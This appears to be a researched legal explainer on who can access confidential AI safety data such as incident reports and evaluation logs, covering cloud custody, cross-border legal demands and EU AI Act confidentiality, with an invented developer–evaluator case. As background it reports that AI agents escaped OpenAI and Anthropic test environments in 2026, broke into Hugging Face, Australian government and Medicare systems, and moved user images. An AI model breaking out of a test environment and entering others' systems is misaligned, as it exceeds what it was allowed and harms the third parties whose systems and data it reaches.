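# Who can get at confidential AI safety data: custody, foreign legal demands and protection

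## What is confidential AI safety data, and who holds it?

Safety data means confidential records about the risks of AI systems. Most of these records are incident reports or evaluation logs. An incident report describes a harmful or unexpected event involving an AI system, and a company either sends it to an authority or keeps it to itself. An evaluation log records the prompts, outputs, tool calls (commands the model issues to other software) and scores from a test of a model. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic produce most of these records, but the companies that rent them storage, outside organisations that test their models, and regulators also hold copies. Any organisation that holds a copy is a custodian, whether or not it created the data. Each additional custodian gives courts, government agencies, new owners and thieves another place to look for the data.

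This became a practical matter in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) left an internal OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI and Anthropic then searched their old test records and found more cases in which their models had reached other people's systems.

### What makes the records sensitive

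Incident reports are often short. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that American state laws on the most capable models require little more than the date of an event and a brief summary. They say a useful report would also explain how well the developer had secured the test environment, how long detection took, and whether the developer had seen anything similar before. Companies can write fuller internal accounts. OpenAI was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally when it disclosed six further incidents in September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

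A candid incident report is dangerous to the company that writes it mainly because it can serve as evidence of fault. If the developer had seen a similar incident before, a court may conclude that it should have prevented the next one. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic admits that it and its testing partner could both have reviewed their transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and a claimant's lawyer would want to see the records behind that admission. Officials already use such documents. When a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on August 4, less than three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, they took their count of more than 17,000 "attacker actions" from Hugging Face's interim technical report.

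Evaluation logs can show fault too, since they often include the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They can also reveal trade secrets, such as how an unreleased model performs and what instructions its developer gives it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for much deeper outside scrutiny of developers but accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. Logs also contain the test itself, which loses much of its value once later models can train on the answers.

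A log may also contain details of an unrepaired weakness in someone's computer system. On July 30, Anthropic published its account of its models entering three organisations' systems. It had begun notifying the organisations three days earlier and had reached only two of them. It withheld most of the transcripts to protect the organisations, since publishing them would have exposed the third organisation's weaknesses before it knew of them. That danger ends once the weaknesses are repaired, but hazardous technical content, such as a general method of attack or a correct answer in a test of knowledge about biological weapons, stays dangerous for as long as the method works.

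Confidential AI safety data can also include personal data. Mint's *OpenAI is going month by month through rogue AI agent activity* reports at least 53 incidents in which an OpenAI agent took an image from ChatGPT user activity and transferred it elsewhere. According to Infostart's *Itt a baj, az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája privát felhasználói képeket töltött fel* (2026), a Hungarian news report, OpenAI said that the users had agreed to let their data be used to develop models, and that it had removed the links between images and accounts and could not restore them. Removing identifying details (de-identification) protects users if a stranger obtains the logs, but it presumably also prevents OpenAI from telling a user that a picture was theirs.

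### How much there is

OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of logs, working backwards month by month. According to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, the process starts with a broad search, AI systems narrow the results in three passes, and human investigators review the remaining cases. The work uses about 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than half a million dollars a day. OpenAI estimates that one person would need around 66 million years to read that much plain text. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports the same volume of logs, but both accounts rely on OpenAI's own statement.

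OpenAI has disclosed that it processes over 9 petabytes of logs a day, according to the engineer Glenn Lockwood's public notes on AI infrastructure. At that rate, the review's 50 petabytes equal less than six days of logs, though much of the daily volume is presumably routine and OpenAI need not keep all of it.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents spread over six runs, or about one run in 23,500. This rate doesn't cover all of Anthropic's testing, because the count leaves out runs with no possible route to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, which relays a report by Axios, gives far larger numbers, but these include behaviour that testers had deliberately tried to provoke.

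An archive of 50 petabytes is too large for anyone to read or remove the names from before handing it over. The developer may not know what its archive contains. In mid-August, for example, OpenAI learned through a review that its models had entered Australian government websites in June. A demand for logs covers more than a demand for incident reports, because reports describe only incidents that somebody has noticed, while logs also record unnoticed ones, as far back as the company has kept them.

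### One log and its five holders

A single test log can contain several parties' confidential information, as this invented case shows. In June, Larch, a developer in California, has Tern, an evaluator in London, test an unreleased model. Tern supplies the test, which requires the model to look for weaknesses in a practice network, and runs it on its own machines. The log contains Larch's private instructions to the model and the model's score. It also describes an unrepaired flaw in a file-sharing program that another company sells, with working steps for attacking it. Two people's names and email addresses are in the log too, because somebody accidentally left them in a file on the practice network. At the end, a Larch engineer has written "same as March, still not fixed".

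Larch stores its copy with a cloud host. Some weeks later, Larch sends an incident report to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, and the Office also asks for the log. In this example, the Office rents its storage too.

| Holder | Where the copy sits | Who can read it | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | Its own systems in California | Staff with access rights | Californian and US federal law |
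| Larch's cloud host, an American company | Virginia, with a backup in Ireland | The host's staff, if the host has the encryption keys | US law for the company; Irish and EU law as well for the backup |
| Tern | London | The staff on the project | UK law, and its contract with Larch |
| European AI Office | Brussels | Officials on the case | EU law |
| The Office's host, a German subsidiary of an American company | Frankfurt | The host's staff, if the host has the keys | German and EU law; possibly US law, through the parent company |

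The two hosts are easy to forget because neither has any interest in AI safety. What they can read depends on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can restore it. If Larch encrypts the log before uploading it and keeps the key, the host's engineers can't read the file they store. If the host manages the keys, which is easier for Larch, the host can produce a readable copy. Developers do rent storage this way. Lockwood, for example, lists Microsoft's Azure service among the components of OpenAI's logging platform.

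Tern's position has close parallels in 2026. All three of Anthropic's incidents involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, an evaluation company that is conducting its own investigation. OpenAI has described two episodes that outside bodies found first. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, identified one on July 28 through its own security monitoring, and Irregular notified OpenAI of the other the next day. So an evaluator may hold a record of a failure before the developer knows about it.

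More custodians can appear after an incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names the security firm CrowdStrike and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research as participants in its investigation. Anthropic was discussing a review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts. Brundage and colleagues note that such access usually rests on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Outsiders can therefore seldom tell whether an evaluator took a copy away or only looked at one.

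The AI Office is a public body, so once it has the log, members of the public can ask for it. Heeter (2023), in *OpenAI Security Practices*, made a similar request in the US, using the Freedom of Information Act to ask for any incident reports, consumer complaints or investigation reports about OpenAI's security from that year. To refuse such a request, an authority needs a public-records exemption, a rule that allows it to withhold the document.

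### Location, privilege, compulsion and theft

Data residency is the country where data physically sits. If Larch keeps the backup of its log in Ireland, a court in California can still order Larch to produce it, because courts and agencies give their orders to people and companies. In American litigation a party must produce what is in its "possession, custody or control", which can include records stored abroad. The CLOUD Act, a federal statute, takes a similar approach to the data that American service providers hold. A legal demand of this type, by one state for data in another, is called an extraterritorial demand. The Irish location still matters, since Irish authorities can act against the data centre and European law may restrict the transfer. Storing data abroad therefore tends to make it subject to a second country's law as well as the first.

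Confidentiality is also easy to confuse with privilege. Tern has a contractual duty to Larch to keep the log secret, but that duty generally gives way when a court orders Tern to hand the log over, which is a form of compelled disclosure. The judge may limit who sees the log, but the other side still gets it. Privilege is stronger because it keeps a document out of legal proceedings even when a party demands it. The best-known privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. A memorandum by Larch's lawyers about the June test would probably be privileged. The log probably is not, because Larch would have made it even without seeking legal advice, and emailing it to a lawyer does not change that.

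The holder's options also depend on whether a request is voluntary or compulsory. If an agency writes to ask for the log, Larch can refuse, negotiate or send a redacted version. A civil investigative demand, which a US agency issues before any lawsuit to obtain documents or testimony, is compulsory, and the agency can ask a court to enforce it. Confidentiality agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law requires but forbid voluntary ones, so Tern would break its contract by answering an informal request but not by obeying an order. Much of what the public knows about the events of 2026 was disclosed voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that state reporting laws arguably did not oblige OpenAI to disclose even the Hugging Face breach.

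Theft and lawful access call for different defences. In an earlier incident, outsiders obtained data about OpenAI's customers from Mixpanel, a web analytics company that OpenAI said it had used to understand how people used its products. The incident didn't involve test logs, but a thief could reach an evaluation log in the same way, through a supplier with weaker security than the developer's. Encryption protects data from someone who copies the disks, but not from a court order that binds whoever has the key. Against such an order, the custodian must rely on raising legal objections in time.

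### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Safety data is kept confidential partly for security, since Larch's log would give any reader a working attack on a program that people still use. Incentives are another reason. Arnold and Llerena observe that while reporting remains largely voluntary, companies that offer information draw more scrutiny than companies that keep quiet. They add that a duty to report the results of risk assessments gives a company a reason to skip the assessments, unless the law also sets a minimum for them. Similarly, an engineer who expects to hear "same as March, still not fixed" read out in court will not type it next time, and Larch's managers will then know less about their own model. This is an inference from incentives, without a measurement of how much exposure deters reporting, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute.

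An incident in Australia illustrates the case against secrecy. An OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, on June 18, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026). OpenAI found the activity in mid-August and notified the agencies concerned between September 10 and 24, at least twelve weeks after the event. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that this was a mistake. Information Age reported that he also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing either. In these cases, the people who most needed to know depended entirely on the company that held the logs.

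OpenAI says that no individual patient or medical records were accessed in Australia, and that notifying an organisation does not imply that its systems were compromised. Outsiders can check such assurances only where agents have left public traces. Transluce, a research laboratory, found data on the open web about agents' activity on US government websites and took it to OpenAI, as Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. Other researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a publicly editable website (Fortune, 2026). Where there is no public trace, the developer and the organisation it notifies decide whether to publish. OpenAI leaves that choice to the organisation, so people whose records the organisation holds may never hear of the matter.

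Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Brundage and colleagues propose audits whose full reports would go to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. That would serve both interests reasonably well, provided the full report stays with its intended readers. But each of those readers becomes a custodian of the report, as does whoever rents them storage.

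## Which governments can demand data stored in another country?

A government that wants a log from another country can order the cloud or communications provider that stores the file to hand over its customer's data, or order the developer to hand over its own records. In American law, the CLOUD Act of 2018 governs orders to providers, while ordinary subpoenas (compulsory requests for documents or testimony) apply to the developer.

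The CLOUD Act covers the messages and files that a provider keeps for its customers, along with its records about those customers. It does not cover Larch's June log while Larch keeps the log on its own machines, because the log is Larch's own data. Once Larch uploads a copy to its cloud host, Larch becomes the host's customer and the Act covers that copy. A company can hold both kinds of data. OpenAI is a provider with respect to people's conversations with ChatGPT, but its test logs are its own business records.

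### Orders to the developer

The "possession, custody or control" test covers data held abroad mainly because of the word "control". Courts generally take it to mean a legal right to obtain the document on demand, and some accept a practical ability to get it. Larch has both the right and the ability to obtain its backup in Ireland. It may also control Tern's copy in London, if their contract lets Larch demand the log at any time. It does not control the copy it sent to the AI Office, because it cannot make the Office return it.

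Agencies use the same wording. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can send a civil investigative demand to anyone who may have relevant documents in their possession, custody or control. A few subpoena statutes also mention geography. One, as published by govinfo, the US government's publishing service, lets investigators require things from any place "subject to the laws or jurisdiction of the United States", but it covers only certain criminal investigations. Most subpoenas don't need such wording because they require whoever controls a document to retrieve it.

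A court can order a company to hand over data only if it has power over that company. Larch has its head office in California, so it can't dispute a US court's power over it. Tern might be able to if it does little business in the US. If Tern succeeded, an American litigant would have to ask an English court for help under the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on gathering evidence abroad.

American developers can face similar demands in other countries. Sookman (2025), a Canadian lawyer, describes a copyright lawsuit that the Toronto Star and other newspaper publishers brought against OpenAI in Ontario. OpenAI argued that the court had no jurisdiction, and Justice Kimmel ruled that it did have jurisdiction over some of OpenAI's operating companies. The case doesn't involve safety data, but a defendant in an Ontario lawsuit has to disclose the relevant documents it controls, wherever it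 keeps them. If an AI agent damaged the systems of someone in Ontario, that person could sue the developer and try to obtain the agent's test logs.

### Orders to the host

The CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute about emails stored in Ireland. American investigators had a warrant for a Microsoft customer's account, but Microsoft refused to produce the messages it kept in Dublin. The federal appeals court in New York sided with Microsoft. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, government lawyers Wall, Blanco and colleagues then asked the Supreme Court whether a provider must disclose material it controls "even if the provider has decided to store that material abroad". Congress settled the question by passing the CLOUD Act before the Court ruled.

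The Act applies to electronic communication services, such as email, and to remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. Larch's host is a remote computing service. An order also requires that American courts have jurisdiction over the provider, which is clear for an American company and arguable for a foreign one that sells to American customers.

Investigators then need the right legal process, and the CLOUD Act left the existing rules on that largely unchanged. A subpoena is enough for basic account details, such as a customer's name and means of payment. Fuller records of how the customer used the account require a court order based on specific facts. For the contents of files, which include Larch's log, prosecutors in practice get a warrant by showing a judge probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. An agency that merely suspects a model is unsafe therefore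 gets little from the Act. Private claimants get nothing from it and have to go to Larch, because American courts have refused to let them subpoena contents from a provider.

Even prosecutors will often go to Larch first. Since 2017 the Justice Department has advised them to seek a business's data from the business itself, and to turn to its cloud host only if asking the business would compromise the investigation. Asking Larch could compromise an investigation if prosecutors suspected its managers of hiding or destroying logs.

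Under *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, as published on govinfo, a provider that receives a valid order must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether that data is inside or outside the United States. An American parent company that can retrieve files from a German data centre must therefore produce them, though only in encrypted form if the customer alone has the key.

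The Act gives providers a narrow right to object. Within 14 days, a provider may ask the court to cancel or narrow the order if it reasonably believes both that the customer is a foreigner living abroad and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a country with which the US has an executive agreement. Britain and Australia have such agreements. Germany does not, so a provider cannot use this procedure to object that disclosure would break German law. It can still raise an older, vaguer argument based on comity, the respect that courts in one country owe to the laws of another.

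Executive agreements also help foreign governments get data from American companies, which was part of Congress's purpose. American law generally forbids providers to give the contents of people's messages to foreign governments. *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*, a 2024 policy brief by Matt Perault and Richard Salgado for the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of British police investigating a crime in Britain who wanted the emails of a suspect there. If an American company held the emails, the police usually had to use a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks another to collect evidence for it. A 2013 US report put the average wait at about ten months. An executive agreement lifts the American prohibition for a country that meets minimum standards on human rights and the rule of law, so its police can go straight to the provider.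 American law then permits, but does not require, the provider to comply.

The US signed its agreement with Britain in October 2019 and its agreement with Australia in December 2021. Salgado (2025) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado* that Britain was using its agreement extensively and Australia was using its own much less. He also urged the government to finish its negotiations with Canada and the EU, which were still open that June.

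These agreements give Larch some protection because they bar foreign governments from intentionally targeting Americans. A company incorporated in the US counts as an American, so British police can't use the agreement to take Larch's log from its host. They can, however, target a member of Tern's staff in London who has an American email account. If the log is attached to one of that person's messages, the police get the log too. Salgado notes that the agreements allow this incidental collection but limit how much the police may keep.

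### Section 702 and the intelligence agencies

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gives American intelligence agencies a looser power over many of the same companies. It lets them collect foreigners' communications from American providers without a separate court order for each person. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that describes how the agencies will choose targets and how they will handle and search what they collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. The government then sends directives telling providers to assist.

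Phone companies, email services and cloud hosts must comply. In 2024 Congress extended this requirement to most other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. The agencies may target only non-Americans whom they reasonably believe to be outside the US, and only to obtain foreign intelligence. They don't need to suspect a crime. According to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), a public radio report, the agencies use the power on hundreds of thousands of people each year.

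Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection under it continued. Congress had allowed directives already in force to run until their expiry dates, and the court had approved the latest certifications on March 17, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported in November that collection can therefore continue until March 17, 2027. Congress had still not renewed the power in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on a volunteer-run news site. Three senior officials had asked Congress to restore it, and members were arguing over whether to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill and whether agents should need a warrant to search the collected data for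 Americans.

A provider that refuses to comply because of the lapse takes an expensive risk. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told KIOS that refusal can cost $250,000 a day and that the court has 30 days to decide a challenge. Yahoo tried to refuse in 2008, during a gap between the previous law and Section 702, and the court held that the old directive still bound the company. If Congress does nothing by March, the agencies will generally need an individual order for each target and probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, which an evaluator such as Tern would rarely be.

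Until then, Section 702 protects Larch but not its correspondents abroad. The agencies may not target an American company or its staff in California, but they may target a Tern employee in London or an official in Brussels if they expect to obtain foreign intelligence. An intelligence agency might well want the working attack in Larch's log. Outsiders would be unlikely to learn of the surveillance, because the court's orders are secret when it issues them.

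### Britain, the EU and China

British ministers can issue interception warrants under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. They can also issue technical capability notices, which require a company to maintain the means of supplying readable data. A judicial commissioner must approve both. Britain applies these powers to companies abroad if they serve people in Britain.

Apple's case shows how far the second power might extend. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain was secretly trying to make Apple disable end-to-end encryption on iPhone backups worldwide. This encryption lets only the user read the data. Apple withdrew the feature for new users in Britain. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but that autumn British newspapers reported a narrower order for British users' data.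 The proceedings are secret, so their outcome may never become public.

Britain demanded that Apple remove encryption, which Salgado argues is worse than demanding a file. British authorities could then have collected readable backups through their CLOUD Act agreement, as could any other government with such an agreement. Hackers and dishonest employees would also have had an easier target. Salgado is equally worried by amendments to the British law that let the Home Secretary require, again in secret, advance notice of technical changes, including stronger encryption or a different period for keeping users' data. A cloud host that planned to delete its customers' logs sooner might have to tell the Home Office first.

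British investigators have less power to obtain a developer's own records from abroad. The Serious Fraud Office tried to use its main power to demand documents against KBR, an American engineering company that did no business of its own in Britain. The UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that Parliament had not extended the power to a foreign company's documents abroad. Larch would have the same defence to that particular power if it stayed out of Britain, but Tern would not, because it is a British company with its copy in London.

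In the EU, the e-Evidence Regulation has applied since August 18, 2026. It lets a judge in one member state order a provider in another to hand over the contents of an account, normally within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The regulation covers any provider that offers services in the EU, including American hosts, wherever it stores the data. It applies only to criminal matters, and orders for contents are generally limited to offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Investigators should normally send the order to the organisation that decides what happens to the data. They may send it to the host instead if they cannot identify that organisation or if approaching it might harm the investigation.

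Under the European system, a state that issues an order must in some cases notify the provider's host country, which has ten days to object. Salgado would like Congress to copy this safeguard. Under the CLOUD Act agreements, a foreign government can send a demand directly to an American company, and neither has to tell the American government. Such requests used to go through the American government.

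Chinese law is broader and vaguer. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 obliges them to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. The agencies must follow "strict" approval procedures, but the law does not require a court's approval. The Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to give these agencies technical support. These provisions do not explicitly cover data abroad, but that may make little practical difference if a Chinese company's staff in Beijing can log in to its servers in Frankfurt, because the agencies can order the staff to retrieve the data.

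### When one country orders what another forbids

A custodian may be unable to obey one country without breaking the law of another. Blocking statutes are designed to create this conflict. Perault and Salgado point out in their brief for CSIS that these statutes can protect people, though courts that want evidence tend to regard them as a nuisance. For example, if Iran ordered Microsoft to wiretap a dissident's email account, the American prohibition would give Microsoft a sound legal reason to refuse.

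Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, works as a blocking statute for personal data. A foreign court's order to hand over such data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, although the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad remain available. Larch's log falls under Article 48 only because of the two stray names. If Larch removed them properly, it would protect the two people but lose its GDPR argument against a foreign order. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, partly fills that gap by requiring cloud providers to guard non-personal data in the EU against foreign government access that would conflict with European law.

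China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, whether or not the data is personal. The law would cover all of a test log stored on a server in Shanghai, even if the log contained no names. Fines run up to 5 million yuan.

Courts have to decide what to do with a company caught between two such laws. The leading American decision is *Aérospatiale* (1987). After a French aircraft crashed in Iowa, the people injured sued the two manufacturers and asked for documents. The manufacturers replied that a French blocking statute prevented them from complying, and that the Americans should use the Hague Evidence Convention. The Supreme Court held that the convention was optional and that the French statute did not take away an American court's power to order production. It told courts to weigh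 the circumstances of each case, and it listed five considerations:

- how important the documents are to the lawsuit;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the information originated in the US;
- whether there is another way to get it;
- how far refusal would harm important American interests, or disclosure would harm those of the country where the information is.

Under this approach, a request for one log from one test would do well, particularly if the test had gone wrong and harmed the claimant, but a request for all 50 petabytes that OpenAI is searching would do badly on specificity. However, an American judge does the weighing, and American judges have usually ordered production.

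The Canadian case against OVHcloud, a French cloud company, shows that a company can risk penalties whether it refuses a foreign demand or complies. On April 19, 2024, the Ontario Court of Justice issued an order to OVHcloud and its Canadian subsidiary. The federal police wanted details of the customers behind four internet addresses, and the servers were in France, Britain and Australia, according to Heise's *Canadian Court*. The order covered only subscriber information and metadata (data about communications, such as their times), not contents, according to privacylawyer.ca (2025), a Canadian lawyer's blog. If OVHcloud disclosed the data outside official treaties, it faced up to €90,000 in fines and six months in prison under French law, according to Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty*. If it refused, it risked being held in contempt of court in Canada.

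French officials said that Canada could obtain the records lawfully through diplomatic channels, according to CANTECH Law's *Ontario Court orders French company to produce records* (2025), and OVHcloud says they promised to process a request within weeks. That looks like a strong argument for the company under the fourth *Aérospatiale* consideration, which is whether there is another way to get the records. Justice Heather Perkins-McVey nevertheless refused to withdraw the order in September 2025. She said she had to balance the state's interests against the company's, and the investigation concerned national security.

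privacylawyer.ca argues that her analysis "goes off the rails" and leans too heavily on *Brecknell*, a controversial decision from British Columbia. In *Brecknell* the court had allowed an order against Craigslist, a Californian website with only an online presence in the province. Other Canadian judges have taken a similar line. McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police*, a law firm's note, reports an order to Snapchat for data in California, in a child abuse investigation.

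OVHcloud did not comply. OVHcloud (2026) confirmed on July 31 that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to obey the order and with obstruction of justice, and said that it would contest the charges. Three days later, Boero (2026), in *Le Canada menace d'attaquer en justice le Français OVHcloud*, described prosecution as only a threat, but the company's own statement is better evidence on this point. OVHcloud's main defence is that each subsidiary is a legally independent company, so a customer's data is governed by the law of the place where it is stored. European cloud customers receive much the same promise when they rent space from a local subsidiary. This defence did not stop the order, and the case will test whether it holds against a criminal charge.

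Judges sometimes accommodate foreign law. In a civil case against BMW, an Ontario appeal court let the company black out irrelevant personal data to avoid a conflict with the GDPR, according to Fasken's *International Comity Prevails* (2024). The claimants lost nothing that bore on their case, though Fasken, which represented BMW, presents the ruling as a victory for comity. A company in Larch's position could reasonably expect to black out the two stray names, but would have much less reason to expect the same for the score or the engineer's note.

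While Canadian authorities were pursuing OVHcloud, another part of the government was warning that Canada's own data faced the same risk. Castanet's *Data stored in Canada can be subject to foreign courts* summarises a government paper which concedes that neither storing data in Canada nor using a Canadian supplier guarantees protection from foreign courts. The government would keep full legal control only if it ran the service itself or used providers that operate entirely under Canadian jurisdiction. Bernier (2026), writing for a large law firm in *Clarifying The Law On Digital And AI Sovereignty*, says organisations can more realistically manage foreign access than block it. The OVHcloud case supports this view, since France blocked the disclosure and the company now faces charges for obeying France.

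### The copy in Frankfurt

In the running example, a German subsidiary of an American company stores the AI Office's copy of the log in Frankfurt. American prosecutors could try to get the copy with a warrant under the CLOUD Act if they had probable cause to believe it contained evidence of a crime. Although the subsidiary is a separate legal entity, the outcome would depend on whether its American parent can retrieve the file. It probably can if its engineers in the US administer the Frankfurt servers.

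The host would answer that European law forbids the disclosure. Germany has no executive agreement with the US, so the host would have to argue from comity. Its case would be respectable, because Larch has the same log in California and the EU has a strong interest in its own regulator's files. The prosecutors would reply that the information came from the US. They would also have little reason to demand it from the host unless Larch had destroyed its copy or they wanted to see what the Office had added to the file.

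| Demand | Could it reach the Frankfurt copy? | What stands in the way | What it has reached or sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| American subpoena to Larch | No, but it reaches Larch's own copies | Breadth and privilege objections | Company documents, as in *Aérospatiale* |
| American warrant to the host | Yes, if the parent can retrieve the file | Probable cause; conflict with EU law | Email, as in Microsoft's case |
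| Section 702 directive | Possibly, through the American parent | A foreign intelligence purpose; expiry in March 2027 without renewal | Foreigners' communications on a large scale |
| British warrant or notice | Possibly, if the host also serves people in Britain | A judicial commissioner's approval; conflict with EU law | Apple's encrypted backups, by press accounts |
| EU production order | Yes, in a serious criminal case | The duty to approach the Office first | In use only since August 2026 |
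| Canadian production order | Possibly, if the host's group also operates in Canada | Conflict with EU law | Subscriber data from OVHcloud and Snapchat |
| Chinese cooperation duty | No, unless someone in China has access | No custodian in China | No specific case described here |

None of these cases involved safety data. Governments might legally be able to use the powers in the table to demand an evaluation log or an incident report, and they could already have used the more secret ones without leaving a public trace. In the inquiries into AI incidents that are on the public record, the state attorneys general and the Australian parliamentary inquiry approached OpenAI directly.

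## How does EU law protect what AI developers send to the AI Office?

The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office obtain safety data such as Larch's log through incident reports and its own requests. Article 78 requires the Office to keep what it receives confidential. That duty can give way to the rights of a company the European Commission wants to fine, and to the public's right to see official documents.

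### What the Office can obtain

The Act's heaviest duties fall on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. Under Article 55, these developers must report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. The Act sets no deadline in days, but an EU code of practice allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an Italian news report. These periods start only when the developer learns that its model was involved, so the code would not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare incident in Australia any sooner, because OpenAI took about two months to find it.

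Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to draw up, including records of adversarial testing. It can also demand any other information it needs to check compliance, which would easily cover an evaluation log. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline, according to a legal article on Mondaq. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able to enforce these requests since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model if the answers are insufficient or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk.

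The Office also supervises most products that a developer builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and lets the Office inspect such a developer's premises in the EU, copy records there and order the developer to retain data. Developers of high-risk products in this group must report serious incidents to the Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to a national authority, so a second public body then holds it. Few such reports are likely before December 2027, when the rules on which products count as high-risk begin to apply.

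Developers may dispute whether these powers cover tests. The Act excludes testing done before a model goes on the market, and Punto Informatico reports that some lawyers think the Commission therefore has no power over models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act applies if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Larch could raise the same objection because its model was unreleased in June. The objection would be much weaker once Larch released the model, because the Act would then require documentation of how Larch had tested it.

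### The requests of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the Commission information without a formal request. Officials said on July 31 that both companies had told them about their incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The duty to report had applied for a year by then, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for failing to report.

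The formal requests followed by August 26, when Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the Commission had already sent requests to more than 30 companies. The Mondaq article's date of August 29 is therefore too late. According to that article, the Commission sent one set of requests to developers of advanced models, about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and another to more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data. The Commission named no recipients until October, when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, in an interview that Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) carried on October 9.

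The August requests were mainly about precautions. On November 6, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents themselves. Virkkunen revealed this the following week at the Web Summit in Lisbon. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, a Portuguese news report, the Office asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents, but her officials could not get an overall picture from the reports and had learned of some cases from the press.

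Virkkunen said in November that information requests always come first and that investigations are also possible. This suggests that the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company, although Punto Informatico called its requests to them an investigation. Whether proceedings are open affects confidentiality, because some of the protections described below begin only then.

### Article 78, paragraph by paragraph

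Article 78 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2025, a year earlier than most of the enforcement chapter it belongs to, which has applied since August 2, 2026. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) lists Article 78 in the same group as the chapter on general-purpose models, and Eurlexa's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) gives the 2025 date for Article 113(b), which covers this group. The July amendments did not change Article 113(b), so Article 78 already applied when OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission in July 2026.

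**Paragraph 1** of Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect confidentiality. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* lists the protected interests, which include intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets (including source code), effective enforcement of the Act, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. Larch's private instructions to its model would count as a trade secret, and the working attack in the log would involve public or national security. Paragraph 1 makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include journalism and the exposure of wrongdoing in the public interest.

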